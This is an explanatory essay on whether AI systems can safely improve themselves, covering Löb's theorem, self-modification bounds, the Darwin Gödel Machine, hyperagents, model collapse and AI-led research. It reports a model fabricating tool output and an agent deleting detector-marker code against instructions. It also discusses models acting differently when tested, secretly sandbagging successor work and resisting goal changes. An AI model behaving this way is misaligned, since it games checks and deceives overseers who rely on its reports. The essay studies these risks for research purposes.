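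Imagine a program that controls a dam. It may move the gates only after proving in T that the new setting will not flood the town downstream. It designs a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms but finds proofs much faster. The program cannot check in advance everything the successor will do, because that would mean doing all the successor's work itself. More generally, a mind that could predict a smarter mind's actions in detail would already be as smart. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

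The program therefore needs a general argument. The successor will choose a setting only if T proves that the setting is safe, and whatever T proves to be safe is safe, so the successor will choose only safe settings. To establish the second premise, T would have to prove, for each setting, "if T proves that this setting is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every setting is safe, including the one that opens all the gates during a flood. If T proves only true statements, it cannot prove this, so the program cannot approve the successor.

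The successor may still be safe. The program's makers might see this because they believe T is reliable, but the program cannot use that belief unless T proves its own reliability. A Gödel machine has the same difficulty when it evaluates a new proof searcher, which will approve later rewrites using proofs the machine has not checked.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is to give the parent stronger axioms than the child. If the dam program uses T plus the axiom "whatever T proves is true", it can approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor cannot approve another program that uses T. A program that starts with ten layers of such axioms can have ten generations of successors, each more capable than the last but with weaker axioms.

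In more elaborate systems the chain of trust never ends, but these systems can allow too much trust. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an agent that must press a button at some time, no matter when. Today's version proves that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it does something else. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and no version ever presses it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a method that avoids this, in which an agent proves only that its goal will hold for an unspecified number of further steps, k, and relies on its successor for k − 1. The countdown prevents endless postponement, but the agent never establishes that its goal will hold for all time. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say their technical solutions only partly resolve the underlying puzzles.

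Another option is to leave the part that checks proofs unchanged. The dam program's successor could search for proofs by any method, as long as the old checker verified each proof before a gate moved. Checking a proof is usually much faster than finding one, and the successor's reasoning would not have to be reliable in general. But the checker would never improve, and the system could not act on a good idea without a proof. Fallenstein and Soares doubt that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They study such agents because they know of no better formal model of reasoning about a smarter successor.

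An agent can also accept high probability instead of certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. To reason this way, an agent needs sensible probabilities for mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved, including statements about the results of its own later calculations.

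*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It works like a market in which traders bet on statements such as "the trillionth decimal digit of π is 7". A statement's probability is the price of a bet that pays one dollar if the statement is true, so before anyone works out the digit, the price should be about ten cents. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If its current prices persistently differed from what its better-informed later prices could be expected to be, a trader could profit from the difference. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the algorithm therefore learns to trust its later beliefs.

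The theorems show that this kind of trust develops eventually, but not how long it takes, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The trust is in the same algorithm after more computation, whereas a mind that redesigns itself must judge a different algorithm. The trust also concerns beliefs, and an agent could believe everything its successor believed but still object to what the successor wanted.

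Demski and colleagues define trust by what an agent would choose: it trusts a later version of itself if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that version. Many agents fail this condition even if their goals never change. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. After heads, an agent that considers only its present situation will refuse, because paying would only lose it $10. Before the toss, it would therefore prefer to rewrite itself so that it pays on heads.

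Wei Dai's updateless decision theory avoids this by recommending the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses its whole plan at once and the outcome depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. They find the result unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a later decision that it could not foresee.

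A more realistic agent makes one decision at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example from Demski and colleagues, the agent presses a red or green button, forgets its choice and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, pressing green is worth $2 on average and pressing red $4, so it may press red both times. To prove that this agent trusts itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that it never faces such traps. They call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and look for weaker ones.

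### Agents that make mistakes

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that the option to self-modify does not harm an ideal agent, one that always takes the best action, if the agent meets two conditions. It must foresee how a modification will affect its later actions, and it must judge every possible future by its current utility function. An agent that judged each future by the utility function it would have by then could rate a future very highly just by adopting a function that gave every outcome the highest score.

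Schaul's *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) is more positive about self-modification. He argues that a system's fixed parts limit what it can eventually achieve, and that making some of them modifiable can only raise this limit, because the system could always set those parts back to their old values and do as well as before. He cautions, however, that the learning process could get in the way.

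In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) drop the assumption that the agent is perfect and ask how much value it might lose in the worst case. In their model, the agent can get between 0 and 1 unit of value at each step. It discounts the future, so a unit at the next step counts for only γ units now. If γ is 0.9, an endless future can be worth at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 units.

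Tětek and colleagues consider four imperfections. The table gives an example of each, calculated with their formulas and assuming that the correct discount factor is 0.9.

| Imperfection | Example | Limit on the loss, out of 10 | Does the limit rise over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does not always choose the best action | Its choices cost up to 0.1 units, as judged at the start | 0.1 at step 1, about 1 at step 23, all 10 from step 45 | Yes |
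| Its goals are slightly wrong | It misjudges the value of each step by up to 0.01 | 0.2 | No |
| Its beliefs are slightly wrong | Its probabilities are off by up to 0.01 | 1.7 | No |
| It is too impatient | It uses a discount factor of 0.8 | 4.4 | No |

The error sizes in different rows are not comparable, but the difference in the last column is important. An agent that has slightly wrong goals or beliefs but always chooses the action it judges best will never adopt a change it judges to be worse, so it loses no more than it would if it could not modify itself. An agent that chooses badly, however, can modify itself into one that chooses worse.

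For that agent, the limit at step t is the smaller of two numbers, where ε is the size of the initial error:

ε / γᵗ⁻¹  and  1 / (1 − γ)

The limit rises because of discounting. Measured from the first step, a unit of value at step 45 counts as 0.9⁴⁴, or a little under 0.01. Losing all 10 units from then on counts as a loss of only about 0.097, which is within the permitted error of 0.1. The agent might therefore adopt a new version that behaves perfectly for 44 steps and is useless afterwards. One early mistake that looks negligible at the time is enough to cause this. A more patient agent is safe for longer. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same permitted error, the limit allows a total loss only from step 689.

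These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that real agents would do so badly. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. They also note that an agent might become more reluctant to modify itself if it knew it made mistakes, though in their model its reasoning about those mistakes would be subject to the same error.

Their result is compatible with Schaul's argument, which is about the best a system could do. A system that is allowed to modify itself can always stay as it is, so the permission can't make its best possible outcome any worse. But it may still choose a change that harms it. The outcome therefore depends on how reliably the system can recognise a bad change, and the obvious way to do so without a proof is to try the change out.

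### Trying the change on a copy

A digital mind can apply a change to a copy, give the copy tasks and adopt the change only if the results are good. Schaul calls this kind of assessment "copy-and-probe". Steunebrink compares it with modifying oneself in place, where a serious mistake may leave the program unable to undo the change. Using a copy leaves the original intact, but a flawed and powerful copy may be impossible or unethical to stop. Koch therefore mentions sandboxes, isolated environments where the copy can run without affecting anything else. The Darwin Gödel Machine, despite its name, also relies on tests instead of proofs.

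Tests are good at catching large and immediate damage. If a change to the training method leaves a model unable to add, speak or start its next training run, a few minutes of testing will show it. Tests can also reveal side effects that nobody would have derived from the code, as when a copy of Roden's agent drinks some milk. Tests run in the world, or in a faithful imitation of it, need no axioms about the world.

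Rare failures are harder to find. If a new version makes a disastrous mistake in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of containing one. A test also cannot find a mistake that occurs only in circumstances it leaves out. For example, a sandbox with no people in it cannot show how a new version will treat people who depend on it. A capable new version may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, especially if it has goals that the original would reject.

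Damage that builds up slowly can go undetected by every individual test. Suppose each change makes a system 0.5% worse at something, and the test cannot detect differences below 2%. Every version passes when compared with the one before, but after 100 changes the ability has fallen by almost 40%. A system can guard against this by keeping the original and comparing each new version with it too. This works for abilities that somebody thought to measure at the start.

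Some effects of a change appear only after a long time. A 40-step test would find nothing wrong with a version that fails at step 45. Schmidhuber and his colleagues had earlier developed a method, the success-story algorithm, that keeps evaluating changes after the system has adopted them. It periodically checks whether the system has earned reward faster since each surviving change than it did before, and undoes changes that fail this check. However, undoing a change does not reverse what the system did while using it.

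Proofs and tests can also support each other. An engineer might prove that a change cannot affect the part of the program that restores old versions, then test everything else. Steunebrink doubted that anyone could start a Gödel machine and simply wait. He expected people to raise AI systems somewhat as they raise children, with regular tests and corrections.

### When the standard itself changes

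A system that tests a changed version of itself needs a criterion for judging the results. For most changes, it can use the criterion it already has. If the change is to the criterion itself, it has to choose between the old one and the new one.

Suppose a chess program that values winning makes a copy of itself that values beautiful games. The copy sacrifices its queen whenever it can, loses more often and rates its play as a great improvement. The original learns little from this rating, because the copy would approve of whatever its new criterion favours. If the original judges the copy's games by its own criterion, winning, it will reject the change.

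Koch calls this difficulty the "evaluative lock". As with the new standard for marking sums, the mind has to judge the revision by some criterion that stays fixed. Testing the revision on a copy does not remove the lock, because the original still judges the copy from its own point of view.

Koch describes two other ways a criterion can change. The environment may alter it without any decision, as when someone who moves abroad gradually comes to like the local food. Or an agent may commit itself to an experience that it knows will change its preferences in ways it can't predict. Koch takes this case from the philosopher L. A. Paul, whose best-known example is the decision to have a child. A parent may later be glad of the decision, but this doesn't show that it was right by her earlier standards, and the experience itself may have made her glad.

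The lock protects bad goals as well as good ones. If the chess program's owners had wanted beautiful games but had written the wrong criterion by mistake, the program's careful test would preserve their mistake. Schaul makes the related point that a system learning without outside information can use feedback to correct its behaviour but has no way to correct the feedback itself. He thinks that anyone building a superhuman system should keep checking it from outside and be ready to intervene. People can then revise the criterion by their own standards, provided the system does not resist, as an agent that wanted to preserve its goals might.

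### Whether a mind would take the risk

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that a mind might decide not to build a successor whose goals it could not verify. He starts from the familiar worry that people may create an AI more capable than themselves, fail to give it the goals they intended and lose control of it. An AI that considered making a more capable AI would face the same danger, because its successor might have different goals, compete with it for resources and be able to defeat it. Salib's claim is that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to, rather than that self-improvement would be technically difficult.

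Salib uses Omohundro's reasoning about goal preservation to argue against the usual forecast. Omohundro expected a system to protect its goals by improving itself carefully. If no amount of care is enough, the system has the same reason to leave itself unchanged. Löb's theorem and the limits of testing give Salib some support, since they show that complete assurance is hard to get.

But a mind can act without complete assurance, and some improvements carry very little risk. Adding memory leaves its goals unchanged, as does switching to a faster subroutine that provably returns the same answers. An AI may also have an advantage over people trying to align one, because it can start from an exact copy of itself, whereas people have to convey their goals to something quite unlike them. The copy helps only if the AI can tell which parts of itself encode its goals, and current language models show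 little sign that they can. Salib's argument is therefore strongest for an opaque mind that would have to train its successor from scratch.

Refusing to improve can be risky too. Suppose an AI expects its developer or its rivals to build better systems whatever it does. It estimates that it has a 20% chance of achieving its goals if it stays the same. It thinks a successor would have a 50% chance of keeping those goals and, if the successor kept them, an 80% chance of achieving them. Building the successor then gives a 40% chance of success, double the chance if the AI stays the same. Rivals that all reasoned this way might do better to agree to stop, but each would need to verify that the others had stopped.

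An AI must also care about the distant future for a distant danger to deter it. The agent in the numerical example gives little weight to losing everything after step 44. A system that cares only about finishing its current task, or does not mind being replaced, has even less reason to refuse. Other systems might share Salib's concern but wrongly believe they had solved the problem.

Finally, the AI may not get to make the decision. A laboratory can train a new model whether or not the old one approves, even if the old one helps with the work. The old model's reluctance would matter if it could refuse to help or secretly do the work badly, and its developers might find it hard to tell deliberately bad work from an ordinary failed experiment.

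## Improvement without self-understanding

In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski observed that he could not make himself the greatest brain surgeon by operating on his own brain. He would have to find the part that was good at surgery, improve it, and use the improved skill to operate on it again. Brains are too interconnected to have a separate part for surgery, and Cegłowski expected artificial minds to be much the same. He described trained networks as fairly opaque and saw no place in them to keep making adjustments, so the only way to improve one was to train it again on more data.

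The AI researcher François Chollet raised a different objection in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), arguing that intelligence lies partly in a mind's surroundings, including its body, upbringing, tools and culture. A gifted child who grew up ten thousand years ago could not have become a physicist. Chollet thought that our environment limits us more than our brains do, so improving a brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up one conveyor belt does not make a factory produce more. If he is right, even perfect self-understanding would be of limited use to a machine, because most of what it needed would lie outside it.

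Minds have improved without anyone understanding them. Over about three million years, evolution roughly tripled the size of our ancestors' brains. Animal breeders have changed chickens much faster, mainly by choosing which birds would reproduce, without working out how a chicken grows. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens from lines unchanged since 1957 alongside a modern line, on the same feed. At eight weeks the old type weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the modern type 4.2.

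Training also improves a neural network without understanding it, although it does not rely on chance. The algorithm adjusts all the weights together, so it does not need to find the part responsible for a particular skill, and the interconnections that would stop Cegłowski's surgeon are not an obstacle.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games. It surpassed all human players within three days, although people had built up their knowledge of Go over many centuries. Yudkowsky accepted that a mind needs some experience of its environment but argued that this doesn't show it needs a lot.

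Go is unusually well suited to this kind of improvement because its rules are exact, so the program can simulate the whole environment, and every game has a clear winner. Chollet's objection is stronger where a mind cannot simulate its surroundings exactly or tell so easily whether it has succeeded.

### Rewriting the program around a model

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied selection to AI agents that write software. Each agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that gives the model instructions and tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite this program but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

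The machine starts with one agent, which can run commands and edit files, and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring. A fixed procedure examines the parent's code and the records of its failures and proposes a new feature. The parent adds the feature to its own code, producing a new agent. The machine tests the new agent on ten programming tasks and, if it does well enough, on more. It discards agents that can no longer edit code and adds the rest to the archive, even those that score worse than their parents.

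Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, while later ones could view selected lines and replace specific text. Some also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

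Two comparisons suggest that it mattered to let improved agents make later changes and to keep older agents available. Progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the changes. When the machine kept only the latest working agent, one bad change held back everything after it. The line that led to the best agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents, so accepting only immediate improvements would have ended that line.

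A February 2026 audit by OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems in training. Of the 138 often-failed problems it examined closely, at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The 50% score is therefore a poor measure of absolute ability. The improvement is harder to dismiss, because the same model powered the agents at the start and at the end, though better tools may have helped it use solutions it had memorised. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, a benchmark not used in that run, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

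By Koch's definition, many of these changes are reflexive if the procedure that proposes features counts as part of the system. The procedure represents a weakness, such as a clumsy editing tool, and uses that representation to guide the repair. But it represents only the surrounding program, which is ordinary readable code. The machine improved the part of itself it could read and didn't change the opaque part, which does most of the thinking. The brain-surgery argument doesn't apply to the readable part, where the machine can find the editing tool and replace it.

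### Improving the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the procedure that proposed new features. People had designed that procedure for programming, and the system relied on the assumption that getting better at programming also makes an agent better at rewriting itself. Getting better at writing poetry would not help an agent rewrite itself in the same way.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the procedure for making changes into the same editable program as the agent that does the tasks. In one experiment, the system had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper and design rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. Its score on paper review rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a human-designed reviewer. The first agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the rise is less impressive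 than it looks. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that researchers had adapted to the task by hand scored 0.59, but the difference between that and 0.71 was not statistically significant.

A further experiment tested whether the system had become better at improving agents in general. The researchers had versions that had developed on paper review and robot training build agents to grade answers to olympiad mathematics problems. The original improvement procedure typically achieved nothing in 50 rounds, while the evolved ones produced much better graders. Nearly all the benefit came from the evolved procedure, not from the accompanying task-solving part. Among other things, the system had given itself a lasting memory and a way to track which changes had worked.

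So a system can change the mechanism that changes its rules, which is Koch's third level of depth, without understanding the model at its centre. The paper's main experiments kept the evaluation method and the rule for choosing parents fixed, and the researchers say they have not shown improvement that speeds itself up. Another approach, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, changes how the system chooses parents. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it judges an agent by all its descendants, because an agent with a mediocre score may still produce excellent ones.

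### Changing the weights

Other systems improve how the model itself is trained. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) has language models propose changes to a program, runs each version and builds on those that score best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) whose entries may be complex numbers, using 48 multiplications. The previous best method, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, and it also made one of the operations used to train Gemini 23% faster. This shortened Gemini's training by 1%, because the operation was only a small part of it.

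In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a model write its own training material. The model read a passage, wrote notes on what followed from it, and trained on the notes, which changed its weights. The researchers tested it with questions about the passage, which it could no longer see, and rewarded it for writing notes that led to better answers. It answered 47% correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it learned from more passages, it did worse on questions about earlier ones.

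The model learned which notes worked but did not need to represent any of the weights the notes would change, so in Koch's terms the modification was blind to the mechanism.

| System | What it changes | What stays fixed | What judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The program around a model | Weights, procedure for proposing changes, choice of parents | Programming tests |
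| Hyperagents, main experiments | The program and the procedure for improving it | Weights, choice of parents | Tests and past human decisions |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for a given problem | Weights during the search | A scoring program for each problem |
| Self-adapting language model | Weights | The training procedure and reward | Questions with known answers |

### When loops level off

Every row of the table includes a check on the result other than the model's own judgment. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues removed such checks and had models answer questions, look for mistakes and revise their answers. GPT-4 first answered 95.5% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, but its score fell to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89% after two. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should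 stop revising, its score rose to 97.5%.

A model that makes few errors can lose more than it gains by revising its answers. Suppose it answers 95 of 100 questions correctly. If revision makes 5% of its correct answers wrong and corrects 20% of its wrong ones, it loses 4.75 correct answers and gains 1, so its score falls to about 91. To benefit from revision, it would have to recognise its own mistakes much more reliably.

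Jiang Zhang and colleagues, whose theorems on self-description appear above, use this result and others to argue that current self-improvement loops consistently level off. They classify nearly all current systems as weak self-improvers, which get better at tasks within a fixed framework. In July 2026 they found no deployed system that had convincingly improved its own ability to improve. The hyperagents experiments provide some evidence that a system can do this in the laboratory, but they ran for only 50 or 100 rounds on a few tasks.

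The result from 2023 no longer describes the best models well. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, learned to reason by attempting problems while a program checked its final answers. During training, its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, and it began to recheck its own steps without being shown how. A model can therefore learn to correct itself and then do so on new problems without help. But R1-Zero learned this from outside feedback, which supports the narrower claim that an improvement loop needs some check that does not share the model's mistakes.

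That judge can be a program. Schaul describes a closed system that tries to prove mathematical theorems, with a built-in proof checker that rewards every valid proof. The system also invents intermediate statements, proves them and reuses them, so it could in principle reach theorems that no human has proved. He adds that the system needs good feedback and must also keep producing sufficiently varied experience. The judge cannot reward a better proof if the system never tries it.

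In model collapse, models lose variety and deteriorate because they train on text from earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature* in 2024, trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. When they gave the ninth-generation model a passage about medieval building, it continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

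When each generation of a model learns from text written by the one before, rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence out of 1,000, and each generation learns from 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of those sentences contains the fact is about 37%. Once a generation has missed the fact, later generations have no way to learn it.

This assumes that each generation's text replaces everything before it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues added the new text to the old instead, and the models did not collapse. They also analysed a simple statistical model, in which the error after n generations depends on how the data are kept:

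replacing the data: error proportional to n

accumulating the data: error proportional to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

After 100 generations, the error in the first case is 100 times its original value, while in the second it never exceeds 1.65 times that value. Jiang Zhang's team cites a more pessimistic result from Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, who concluded that even a tiny share of synthetic data can prevent a larger training set from improving a model. The two findings are compatible because an error can stay within a limit and still stop falling.

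Neither calculation includes checking the synthetic data before using it. If a model generates a thousand proofs and a checker removes the invalid ones, the remaining proofs contain new information for the model about which proofs work. Model collapse is therefore a serious danger for a system that learns from whatever it produces, but a much smaller one for a laboratory that keeps its original data and can test new material.

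### AI systems that build their successors

If the system is defined to include the whole laboratory, it can improve itself without any model rewriting itself. A model can write the code that trains the next model, run experiments and compare the results, as human engineers do. The engineers who built today's models didn't understand how those models work, so an AI system that took over their job wouldn't need to either.

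Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This percentage doesn't measure Claude's share of the progress, because a model could write thousands of lines for routine tools while a person made the one decision that determined whether the next model was better.

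A September 2026 post by Anthropic on measuring the pace of AI development gives a more relevant figure. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervise this work. Both sets of figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings behind the second set.

People who work with AI can easily misjudge how much it helps them. In 2025 the research organisation METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. Afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks had taken them 19% longer with the tools. Those tools are long out of date, so the trial is weak evidence of how useful today's systems are, but it is still a reason to prefer measurements to impressions.

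An outside test had more mixed results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the questions, using an OpenAI model, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a general failure rate, but they suggest that carrying out research and knowing what counts as a good result are separate skills, and that AI systems were more advanced in the first.

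### What limits this route

A laboratory that automates part of its research speeds up only that part. Suppose that thinking and programming take 70% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes 30%. If an AI system does the thinking and programming 1,000 times faster, the whole project becomes only about 3.3 times faster:

1 / (0.3 + 0.7/1000) ≈ 3.3

Yudkowsky considered a similar case in his reply to Chollet. He thought progress might speed up 50 times if researchers' minds ran 1,000 times faster but their computers did not. In the simple model above, this would require waiting to take up only about 2% of the time. He expected the faster researchers to choose smaller experiments to reduce the waiting, but some experiments cannot be made smaller. Testing whether a method works in a very large model eventually requires training one, which can take months.

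Whether better ideas can make up for scarce computing power is an open question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this using data on four AI companies. One version of their analysis suggested that researchers and computing power can replace each other fairly easily, but another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggested that they hardly can. Data on so few companies could not settle which was right.

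Physical limits leave much more room for improvement. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A modern AI chip uses somewhat less than 10⁻¹² joules for each arithmetic operation. Even if every operation had to erase 10,000 bits, the chip would be using more than 20,000 times the minimum. For the foreseeable future, energy is a limit mainly because power stations, data centres and chip factories take years to build. A system that found more efficient algorithms could delay the need for new facilities, but it could not build them by rewriting itself.

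Time is a firmer limit when the experiment involves the world outside the computer. A system can play millions of games of Go in a day, but when it tests whether a new battery lasts ten years, or whether people still trust an adviser after six months, faster thinking helps only with designing the study. Chollet's objection applies here because the environment determines how long the study takes.

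The last limit is how reliably the system can judge results. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Jenny Zhang's team found that the model sometimes wrote that it had run a test, and even made up the output, without using any tool. The researchers had the machine evolve agents that did this less. To detect made-up results, they had the program insert a marker whenever the model really used a tool, so a marker in the model's own text meant it was imitating tool use.

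One agent reached a score of 1.67 out of 2 by honest means, such as removing invented results from the text. Another reached 2 after only two modifications by deleting the code that inserted the markers, although it had been told to leave them alone. This left no markers for the detector to find. The researchers had hidden the detector from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more common when it was not hidden.

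More computing power doesn't fix a fault like this, because a faster search would have found the perfect score sooner. In mathematics and some kinds of programming, results can be checked reliably, so systems can improve with little supervision. Only the people who had done the research could reliably judge the two papers in Kirgis's study.

### What is lost without understanding

Chicken breeders selected for growth and got it, but some of the birds had legs that could not carry the weight. When Toby Knowles and colleagues examined flocks in the United Kingdom in 2008, more than a quarter of the birds walked badly at about 40 days old. Selecting for one trait also changes the traits connected with it, and breeders who don't know the connections discover them afterwards.

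A system that improves by trial and error can find that a change raised its score without understanding why. It then cannot predict where the improvement will stop working or which later change might undo it, so it can only test again. Understanding why the change worked would let it predict some of these effects and work out which tests to run.

When a system changes its weights rather than its code, people also lose a means of supervising it. Jenny Zhang and colleagues could see exactly how the dishonest agent had cheated by comparing the old and new versions of its code. If training had produced a similar trick in a model's weights, they would have seen only many slightly different numbers. Her team warns that repeated self-modification could make even the code too complicated for people to follow.

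People can sometimes work out what a system has learned after it has improved. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the chess program AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, for concepts missing from human play. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and the grandmasters then did better on new positions of the same kind. AlphaZero stayed the same while the researchers studied it. When a laboratory replaces its models every few months, researchers have much less time, and what they learn about one model may not apply to the next.
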